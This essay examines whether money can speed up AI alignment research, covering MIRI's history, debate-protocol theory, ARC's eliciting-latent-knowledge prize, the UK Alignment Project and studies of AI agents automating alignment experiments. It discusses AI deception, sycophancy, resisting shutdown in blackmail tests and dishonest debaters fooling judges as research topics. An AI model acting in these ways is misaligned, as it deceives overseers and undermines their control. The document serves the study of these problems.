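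The Manhattan Project began after scientists had already discovered that uranium nuclei can split. James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence for fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained it. None of them was trying to build a bomb. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and looked for an element that would sustain one, but he didn't discover fission. The bomb came 13 years after Chadwick's discovery, and the project covered only the last three of those years.

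### The COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and British regulators authorized the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December that year. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they would normally have run one after another. Governments and firms also paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away.

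The trials had both a parallelizable part and a serial one. To measure how well a vaccine works, researchers must wait until enough participants fall ill, and they reach that number sooner if they enroll more people. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled more than 40,000. But enrolling more people could not shorten the three weeks between the two doses, or the median of at least two months of safety data that the US regulator wanted after the last dose.

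Much of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines was far older than the pandemic. In 1990 researchers showed that injecting messenger RNA into mice could make their cells produce a chosen protein. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter the RNA to reduce the unwanted immune reaction it provoked. Other researchers spent years working out how to deliver it in tiny droplets of fat. In 2017 a group working on MERS, another coronavirus disease, published a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs, and the makers of the leading RNA vaccines used the same method.

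Funding can fail to produce a quick result when a piece of the science is missing. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Despite decades of well-funded work and several large trials, no HIV vaccine has reached general use. The virus mutates quickly and hides from the immune system, and researchers have not yet found a way to overcome this.

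### Alignment theory or broad basic science

The history of nuclear physics supports funding a wide range of basic science more than it supports funding early work on a particular threat. In 1932, a funder who wanted to prepare for atomic weapons would not have known to pay for Hahn's chemistry. The coronavirus work is a closer precedent for early alignment theory. After MERS, researchers deliberately prepared for a family of threats before anyone had seen the virus that caused the pandemic. But they had a related virus to study and could test their designs on animals. Early theoretical alignment work most resembles this when researchers can check it, for example with a proof or on a small AI system.

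Industry relies on recent academic research less often than these two cases suggest. *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (Mansfield 1991) surveyed 76 large American firms and found that about 11 percent of their new products would have come substantially later without recent academic research. Mansfield left out the effects of older science because they are hard to measure, so the figure understates how much firms depend on earlier work. It also doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted which research the firms would need.

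Another disadvantage of funding broad science is that $40 million would probably change little there, since governments already spend billions on mathematics and computer science. The same money might double the effort on some questions about what an AI system's goals are. This argument depends on those questions being neglected rather than on how much serial research time they need.

### When nobody knows the steps

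A firm that builds an oil platform can list most of the tasks before it starts. Even for uncertain projects, Scherer assumes that the sponsor can identify the approaches in advance. In early theoretical work, identifying a plausible approach may be most of the job. If so, a measured elasticity is a poor guide, because it captures the cost of doing known tasks sooner and leaves out the time needed to discover the tasks. Ord's business examples, with lead times of a couple of years at most, have the same limitation.

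A sponsor who runs every approach at once gives up the chance to use each attempt to improve the next. Scherer considered this, and thought ideas probably spread more usefully from earlier attempts to later ones than between simultaneous ones. This favors an early start, since a researcher who learns that a definition fails can choose a better question the next year. How much it favors one depends on how quickly researchers get feedback. A program that starts late can still fit in many rounds if it takes a month to discover that a definition fails, but only two rounds per decade if it takes five years.

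Scherer's work also suggests why past theory may have taken longer than necessary. He observes that small university research projects typically make one attempt at a time, and his model shows why this makes sense when an early result isn't worth much more than a late one.

A late program could also have too little variety in its approaches. Scherer warned that when one organization runs several approaches at once, they tend to follow a narrow line favored by its professional leaders. He cited the Air Force's early commitment to one way of protecting missiles from the heat of reentry. A funder who rushed money into alignment theory could likewise end up with many versions of the leading idea. Avoiding this would require researchers who already understood the field and disagreed with its leaders, and training them takes years.

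## What the record of alignment theory shows about its pace

Alignment theory is old enough that its record bears on three of the argument's premises: that theory takes a long time, that money can't shorten that time by much, and that people who start early work on the right problem.

MIRI has the longest record, which it dates in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in the risks of AI. It focused on agent foundations from 2013 until 2017, when it moved most of its effort to other research. So this kind of theory was MIRI's main focus for only about four of its first 20 years, which is a short test of a claim about work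 that takes decades.

### Logical uncertainty

Agent foundations covers questions such as how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of, and when it can trust a smarter successor. Work on another question, logical uncertainty, led to an important result in 2016.

Nobody can compute the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person gives each possible digit a probability of 10 percent. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what they know. The definition of π determines the digit, so the reasoner would have to give the correct digit 100 percent and the others zero. An AI system that designs its successor has a similar problem, because it can't work out everything the successor will do and needs reasonable probabilities instead.

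In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed how to define consistent probabilities for logical statements, but not how a reasoner with limited computing time could find good ones. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so the share's price acts as a probability. Every day a reliable program proves a few more theorems, and traders, which are reasonably fast programs themselves, buy and sell shares. The prices count as good if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

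Many sensible properties follow from this condition. Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 5 percent as the market moved through the digits of π. A trader could keep buying sevens and get richer without limit, so the price has to settle near 10 percent unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits. Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that finds such prices by considering every possible trader. It is far too slow to run in practice, and the theorem guarantees good prices only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes.

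A small team at MIRI got this result about three years after the institute made agent foundations its focus. That is fast compared with most of the histories from mathematics and physics. Making use of the result has been slower. In 2020 Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, was still writing up a shift in perspective that he thought it suggested, and nobody has turned the result into a method for training a safe AI system.

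### Why MIRI changed course

In 2017 MIRI started a program that it later described as engineering-heavy. It aimed to find a practical way to build AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections used to train neural networks. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the program had "largely failed". Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that he didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He and Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left.

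This judgment did not cover agent foundations, a separate program that continued on a smaller scale. At the start of 2024 MIRI made a broader one, writing that the whole alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research. In December MIRI (2024) said that its new focus was informing policymakers and the public, and that it considered an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments made an international effort to suspend frontier AI research.

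Those statements compare D with T, and T had become much shorter. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in 9 years. Someone with that forecast should expect a 15-year program to finish too late, even if it is going perfectly. So MIRI could have been right to give up hope of finishing in time even if it had learned nothing new about how long the theory takes.

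Long serial depth is one possible explanation for the slow progress. MIRI gave some support for it in its 2020 update, writing that research is often held up by the wrong way of looking at a problem or the lack of a simple formalism. Its favorite public work that year was two new frameworks. In Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one describes the situation. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism covers reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. The two frameworks have different starting points, which fits Soares's complaint that each new theorist sets off in a new direction. But nobody has a list of the remaining steps, so the serial depth is unknown.

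MIRI may also have worked on the wrong problem. Its 2017 program was a bet that people could build AGI on foundations other than gradient descent, and nearly all the progress since has come from gradient descent. Even if the program had succeeded, MIRI would have had to persuade developers to give up a method that was working. The case against agent foundations is weaker, since a theorem about reasoning in general might still apply to neural networks. But *Logical Induction* is a correct result, reached fairly quickly, that nobody has managed to apply. The problem there looks more like the choice of question, or a missing next step, than slow proofs.

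Finally, very few people tried. The first commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update estimates that perhaps 10 to 20 people have ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter thinks people could solve technical alignment within ten years, and compares the situation to physics in the late 1800s. Physicists of that period spent decades looking for the ether, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but couldn't give up the usual notions of space and time. Einstein's answer then seemed sudden. If alignment is similar, more people with different assumptions would find the answer sooner. But people choose this example, like that of general relativity, because somebody did find the answer.

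More money alone probably wouldn't have fixed the shortage of people. If a funder had offered MIRI twice as much in 2018, the result might well have been no more theory. MIRI (2024) reports spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, or roughly $29 million to $36 million in total across all its work. It hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019 and hadn't needed one. It also made no effort to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022. Most of the 2017 program was secret by default, so outsiders couldn't find its mistakes or continue it.

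All three explanations fit the record, but working on the wrong problem and having too few people seem to fit it slightly better than serial depth, because the best-documented step took little time.

### The case for continuing

Defenders of mathematical safety research think it is too early to abandon it because of short timelines. They argue that the deadline may be further off than many expect, and that if it is near, other approaches will probably fail too. They also distinguish AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. They think experimental methods, laws and human oversight might keep the first kind under control for a decade or, optimistically, two, but they don't expect this to work for the second. This argument in effect moves the deadline for theory from the first AGI to the first superintelligence. That makes T longer only if somebody can hold development at the earlier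 stage, and Soares expects that to last a handful of years at best.

Another defense is that experimenters often study problems that theorists described years before. The blackmail tests that Leike discusses are an example, since researchers had predicted by 2008 that goal-directed systems would tend to resist shutdown. That prediction came from an informal argument rather than a theorem, so it is better evidence for conceptual work than for mathematics. Defenders also argue that mathematicians aren't always suited to machine learning, so funding them takes few people away from experiments.

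One researcher who largely agrees with this defense worries that theory about agents may help people build more capable AI. Work on planning, search and decisions is useful for both alignment and capabilities, and it's hard to tell in advance which a given idea will help more. The researcher had kept several ideas private for over a year for that reason. The defenders consider mathematical work among the least risky kinds of safety research. Even so, if many theorists keep their ideas private, few people can work on the same idea at once, however much money the field has.

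### Debate from 2018 to 2025

The separate steps in the development of debate theory are better documented. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. The method is meant to let people supervise systems whose work they couldn't evaluate unaided, because a lie should be harder to defend than to expose.

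Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, set out the mathematics behind this hope. Let x be the question, y the proposed answer, c₁, c₂ and so on the arguments that the debaters make in turn, and v the judge's check of the finished debate. The answer is right if

∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ ∀c₄ … v(x, y, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, …) = true

The first debater has an opening argument and a further argument for whatever the opponent replies, until the judge is satisfied. This is like a player claiming a forced win in a board game. The judge can't search every line of play, but can check the one the players follow. If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems far too hard for the judge to solve directly.

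By 2020 experiments had revealed a serious difficulty, which Beth Barnes described that December as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, so the judge sees only plausible steps and no refutation. The 2018 theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the error.

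In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a partial solution called doubly-efficient debate. One debater commits to the complete computation behind an answer, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent who has far more. But somebody must be able to carry out the whole computation. If each claim rests on 99 others and the argument goes three levels deep, there are 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom.

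Brown-Cohen and his colleagues then proposed a way to avoid most of that work in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The first debater, Alice, divides the claim into subclaims. The second, Bob, only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is wrong, and the two debate that subclaim. In the example with 100 steps, Bob can now rate every step 99 percent likely to be true instead of finding the false one. He then expects about one error, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

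However, an honest Alice can fail in the same way. If her 100 steps are all true but hard to check, Bob's estimates of 99 percent for each step still leave her conclusion in doubt. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Without stability, Alice may be unable to establish a true argument, although an honest Bob can still defeat a false one.

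### Results from 2026

Theorists have added several results this year. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed that if a circuit of s elementary operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, which is 23 bits for a million operations. They also found that showing that some efficiently solvable problems need even slightly more than log₂(n) bits, where n is the length of the question, would prove new limits on what small circuits can compute. Complexity theorists have tried to prove such limits for decades, and an extra alignment grant is unlikely to help much.

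Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improved on the 2025 protocol. In their example, Alice claims that a modeling assumption is justified because most published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose she says that two thirds of the papers do. If the truth is that most don't, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misrepresented. Bob can pick one of her supporting papers at random and will catch a lie with probability

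(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single lie could decide the result, so Bob would have to check them all. The new rules let him object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds case. If the argument has d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d per debate. With three levels that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates catch a false claim 95 percent of the time. Each debate requires one human judgment, whereas the alternative was to check about 970,000 claims. They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgments but not examine how they are made. This proof should save some theorists years of trying to remove the limit within this framework.

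Lechner and colleagues examined a more basic assumption in most earlier theory, that the debaters already know how the judge will decide, although debate is meant to be a way of training them. In one example they constructed, debaters who compete get half their answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. They also found that unreliable judges can greatly increase the number of mistakes. If the debaters make m mistakes in the worst case with a perfect judge, they can make on the order of m × k mistakes when the judge errs k times. With an m of 20 and 100 bad judgments, that means thousands of mistakes. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate eventually comes close to the rate of bad feedback.

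Debate theory models AI systems as having more computing power than people. Lechner and colleagues think the systems' advantage is more likely to come from what they have learned about the world. If they are right, seven years of theory may have focused on the wrong difference between people and AI.

### Could more people have shortened the gaps?

The main steps depended on one another less than their order suggests:

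| Result | What it needed from earlier debate theory | Related mathematics already available |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | nothing | alternating Turing machines (1981) |
| Obfuscated arguments (2020) | the 2018 proposal and trials of it | none needed |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | the 2020 problem | delegating computation to competing provers (2013) |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | the 2020 problem | online gradient descent (2003) |
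| Sensitive debate (2026) | the 2025 idea of stability | randomized certificate complexity (2008) |
| Learning through debate (2026) | the 2018 proposal | online learning theory |

The obfuscated arguments problem took two years to come to light. Finding it probably required trials, which more staff could have run sooner. Doubly-efficient debate came nearly three years later, although the problem was public and much of the relevant mathematics already existed. This delay seems similar to the one before somebody broke SIKE, when the pieces existed but no one had connected them. The 2025 protocol addresses the same problem in another way, so a second team could perhaps have started on it in 2021. Lechner and colleagues' question doesn't seem to depend on anything after 2018.

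The clearest case of serial work is the step from 2025 to 2026, which took 16 months. Li and colleagues needed a precise definition of stability before they could show that it matched a quantity complexity theorists already understood. The step is also an example of formalization making work easier to share.

Very few people did this work. Irving co-wrote the 2018, 2023 and 2025 papers and one from 2026, and Brown-Cohen co-wrote nearly all the papers since 2023. The steps so far therefore probably needed well under eight years, perhaps three or four, though that is a guess.

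D could still be long for the whole theory, because nobody has finished it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls all the protocols up to 2025 insufficient in at least some way. Developers have also hardly adopted them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented use of such protocols in production at frontier companies, though Li and colleagues mention a near exception in DeepSeek's mathematical training, where one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Eight years after the first paper, both D and the time needed for adoption are still unknown.

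### A prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Funders have twice tried to pay for many simultaneous attempts at alignment theory. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, did so in early 2022. The problem it posed, eliciting latent knowledge, concerns an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know this, but its trainers see only the video, so they might reward it for telling them what they would believe instead of what it knows. ARC asked for a training method that would reliably get the AI to report what it knows.

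Proposals didn't need any experiments. For each proposed method, ARC tried to describe a possible AI system on which it would fail, so people could learn within days or weeks whether their idea had an obvious flaw. ARC received 197 proposals in about six weeks. It awarded a total of $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each.

Nobody solved the problem. ARC said that the number and quality of entries surprised it, and that some contained tricks and counterexamples new to its staff. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and they were more similar than it had expected. Money therefore produced many attempts quickly, but much less variety. Earlier calculations about parallel attempts assumed independent approaches, and 197 similar proposals may add little more than a few would. The entrants also had only weeks, which favors ideas that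 occur to people early.

ARC then studied heuristic arguments, which are informal but checkable reasons to expect a mathematical system to behave in a certain way. By 2025 this work had led to a precise conjecture, roughly that every sufficiently striking coincidence of a certain kind has a short explanation. UK AISI now lists it as an open problem. ARC took about three years to get from a thought experiment about a diamond to a statement that an outside mathematician could try to prove, and that work looks more serial than anything in the prize competition.

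### The Alignment Project

UK AISI made a larger attempt in May 2025, when it published a plan to divide alignment into problems that specialists could solve without first learning the whole subject. The method is to start from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and look for gaps in it. For systems trained through debate, a developer would have to show that training taught them to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that their behavior stays similar after deployment, and that being right most of the time is safe enough. Each researcher can then work on one gap and assume that others will fill the rest.

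The resulting problems can be narrow. One is whether the computing power that Bob needs in prover-estimator debate can be reduced, or whether the existing bound is the best possible. Another is to find a debate protocol that still works if human judges are systematically wrong about some questions. A third is to define a form of honesty weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least produce a model's best guess. UK AISI thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists, and called most of the questions "parallelizable and modular".

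This contradicts premise 3 more directly than anything else in the record. However, UK AISI was trying to recruit people when it wrote this, and it admitted that many of its problems weren't yet concrete enough to work on. One commenter doesn't expect debate to work but agreed that the plan produces useful problems anyway. The same commenter thought that some vague notions, possibly including "systematic human error", are as large a problem as alignment itself, and that nobody can formalize these first and apply them afterwards. Many of the problems also assume that debate is the right approach. If it isn't, theorists could solve all their separate parts and the whole would still fail. Soares could therefore agree that these problems are parallelizable and still think that finding the right framework is not.

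UK AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project to fund such work. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and were due by 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, comes to about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the awards to 20 February 2026, less than seven months after the launch.

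The response shows that money can attract many researchers quickly, including people from established fields. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. But the program also covers experiments and cognitive science, so not all of the 800 applications were for theory, and an application is weak evidence of how long a newcomer will take to become useful.

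It's too early to judge the grants' results, since UK AISI awarded the first only in 2026. Two papers bear on questions in UK AISI's list, one by Li and colleagues and one by Lechner and colleagues, who used AI tools to brainstorm some of their proofs. Neither lists the Alignment Project as a funder, so these advances show that researchers could make progress on the questions, but not that the new funding produced that progress.

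The funding has also been less steady than long theoretical work needs. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* said applications should reopen that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The first round left 41 shortlisted projects unfunded. Funding them all at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million more.

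## How far empirical alignment work can be bought late

Soares expects work close to how present systems behave to parallelize well and conceptual work to parallelize badly. If he is right about both, early money should go to theory, whichever kind of work matters more, because theory, unlike experiments, can't wait until the need is clear.

Suppose a funder has $40 million now, will have another $40 million in ten years, and wants to spend one sum on theory and the other on experiments. Let G be the gain from starting theory now instead of in ten years. Let E be what the experiments add to the chance that advanced AI turns out safe if researchers do them now, and k the share of that value they keep if researchers do them late. Theory should come first if

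G > (1 − k) × E

Suppose G is 4 in 10,000, as in the earlier illustration, and E is 10 in 10,000. Even though the experiments are worth more, theory should then come first if k, the share of their value that experiments keep when done late, is more than 60 percent, and only then. Since k is high only if people can do empirical work in a hurry, the case for early theory depends on whether they can.

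### Ten alignment failures in two days each

The best evidence that AI agents can do empirical alignment work is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In it, AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared literature survey and a scoreboard of earlier attempts, then proposed a method and wrote it up. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see. The agents couldn't use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

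A method's score on a test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 50 to 80 percent scored 60 percent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

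Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's performance on a test the agents were never told about, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150.

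On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. Anthropic doesn't treat the results as a direct comparison, because the people never saw their ideas run and couldn't improve them. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and because the scores are noisy, the best one is partly luck. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better than the ones in the study.

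So the study provides little evidence about whether agents have better ideas than people. It provides much stronger evidence that someone with money and a good set of tests can get hundreds of attempts in two days, which is what a funder who starts late would need.

### What more time and more agents added

Chen and colleagues also ran two longer searches, each with twelve agents working for a week on a much larger model. The agents had to reduce ten failures at once, and the score combined how many of them improved with how much:

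| Time | Score, 32-billion-parameter model | Score, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| End of day 1 | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| Day 3 | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| End of the week | 21.6 | 38.7 |

Most of the progress came early. On the larger model, the agents submitted 112 more attempts in the last 80 hours, and none was better. They did find methods with far higher scores, but the rules excluded nearly all of these because they made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

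Trammell proposed comparing a large team with a small one on the same problem, and none of these runs did that. The closest was a run on sycophancy in which the five agents couldn't see one another's results. They closed 17 percent of the gap, compared with 23 percent when they could. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than 6 percentage points.

There are signs that extra agents would often have repeated one another. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals used the same published technique. Starting five agents from five different human ideas made their proposals more varied for only about the first 20 methods and didn't improve the result. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found instead that a team of nine agents improved faster and ended with a higher score when the agents were assigned different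 directions.

That earlier study, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) dates to April, concerned a problem that OpenAI researchers posed in 2023, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. People might someday face the same problem when training systems that know more than they do. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

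Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But when they tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly. It's also possible that methods found this quickly tend to fit the models and data used to find them.

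More attempts can also improve the score without making a model much safer. Chen and colleagues took deception methods from different places on the scoreboard and audited them using another AI system that tries to provoke bad behavior. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the scoreboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data a model reads, the middle method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. These results cover only two kinds of failure and a handful of methods, but they suggest that a late surge in spending could soon stop making models much safer.

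The choice of tests mattered more. One team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single test to improve on, and closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, their method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other. A funder who arrives late with money but poor tests may therefore make very little progress. Chen and colleagues originally called the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title sensibly limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure.

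### Research without a score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder kind of task, which was to investigate the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a supply of GPUs for each question. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would any other submission.

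The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and put together two complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of experiments hard to justify and the writing almost impossible to follow, and didn't think the evidence supported the conclusions.

Both agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and badly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mainly added caveats instead of changing course. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same weaknesses when it tried one of the questions.

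Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. But the agents' reviewing process never recommended acceptance either, so bias is unlikely to explain the result.

Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much remained and had been told to use it. More money would therefore have made no difference. The agents lacked judgment about which experiment would answer the question, and a late funder would have to get that judgment from experienced people. Agents may improve, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

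In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters more for alignment than for most research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where success is easy to verify, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer. Coding an experiment or proving a theorem is crisp, but judging what an experiment implies about a future system is fuzzy, and people often get it systematically wrong. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

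Running many experiments can make this worse if they share a weakness. Suppose each safety test would miss a dangerous system 20 percent of the time. Five independent tests would all miss it only 0.03 percent of the time. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, then the chance that they all miss the system is at least 10 percent, however many tests there are. Someone who counts the tests without noticing the shared assumption will be far too confident. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment a developer might release the dangerous system first.

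### Which parts of empirical work are serial

Experimenters often have to wait for a model that shows the behavior they want to study. In an August 2019 interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris 2019), Christiano, then at OpenAI, said that much of the past year's work on debate and a related method had gone into building up staff and infrastructure and scaling up language models. The aim was to let the researchers begin to see the phenomena that interested them. Interpretability has had the same problem. People can't make sense of the filters in small networks trained to read handwritten digits, but they can recognize many of the filters in larger networks trained on photographs.

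Starting early can't shorten this kind of waiting, and the same is true for theory that needs stronger models. More time between the model's arrival and the deadline helps.

Experiments can also take a long time to run. Chen and colleagues' agents produced about 1,600 methods in total, or roughly 32 per agent for each failure, so a round took about an hour and a half. If a failure appears only after an AI system has run for three days, 32 rounds would take more than three months, and if it takes a month to appear, they would take nearly three years. Extra agents can try more methods in each round but can't shorten it. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear this slowly, and warn that alignment might then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

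Finally, new methods build on older ones. One example is learning from human preferences, the main way of training chatbots to behave well. In June 2017 Christiano, Leike and others at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. They trained a neural network to predict which clip people would prefer, then used its predictions as the reward for training. In September 2019 OpenAI applied the idea to GPT-2, which it had announced that February. A year later its researchers used it to train a model to write better summaries. In early 2022 they used it to make a general model follow instructions, and ChatGPT came out that November.

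In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the model on people's choices without a separate network to predict those choices. Chen and colleagues' agents relied on it heavily. In the power-seeking experiments, 95 percent of the agents' methods used preference optimization, mostly the direct version. The agents needed only two days partly because other people had spent six years developing the techniques they used.

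The gap between 2017 and 2019 was largely a wait for a suitable language model. The 2023 method didn't need a better model, and the mathematics behind it was already familiar, so somebody could probably have found it several years sooner. Someone starting from scratch in 2022, with today's budgets, might have covered the same ground in a year or two. That is still a minimum, but a short one compared with the decades Soares has in mind for theory. The early start was still useful, because people had worked out the basic method on video games before anyone had a language model that needed it.

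### Christiano's view, and experiments that guide theory

According to one LessWrong reader, Christiano used an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours to reject the claim that safety research is less parallelizable than other AI research. His remarks to Wiblin and Harris in 2019 suggest a more mixed picture. He described three big uncertainties in his field. One was how to find an approach to alignment that keeps working as systems become more capable, a conceptual question that he thought didn't have much to do with experiments. The other two were well suited to experiments, such as studies of how well people can answer hard questions when they have enough time and help. On that description, a good part of safety research could make use of extra people, but a conceptual part might not.

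He also said his overall picture of alignment had changed a great deal in six years, because he had reasoned incorrectly about many things. He used to think a safe AI system must understand exactly what people want over the very long term. By 2019 he thought the system might only need to respect people's short-term preferences well enough for them to stay in control and correct its course. A theory program that started in 2013 with the first goal could have spent years on a requirement he later dropped.

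One reply to Soares's post is that putting serial work first makes sense only if someone knows which serial work to do, and that knowledge may come from parallelizable research. Debate theory is a clear example, since the 2023 and 2025 protocols were attempts to solve a problem that trials had revealed. Without those trials, theorists might have kept refining the 2018 theorem.

If the choice of theory depends on experiments, G and E in the inequality aren't independent. A funder who puts off every experiment for ten years also lowers the value of the theory they pay for in the meantime. This doesn't apply to all experiments, though. A theorist would probably learn very little from knowing which of 150 training methods best reduces sycophancy in a small model. The experiments useful to theorists test an assumption that a theory depends on, and theorists should help choose them.

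### Reasons to pay for experiments early

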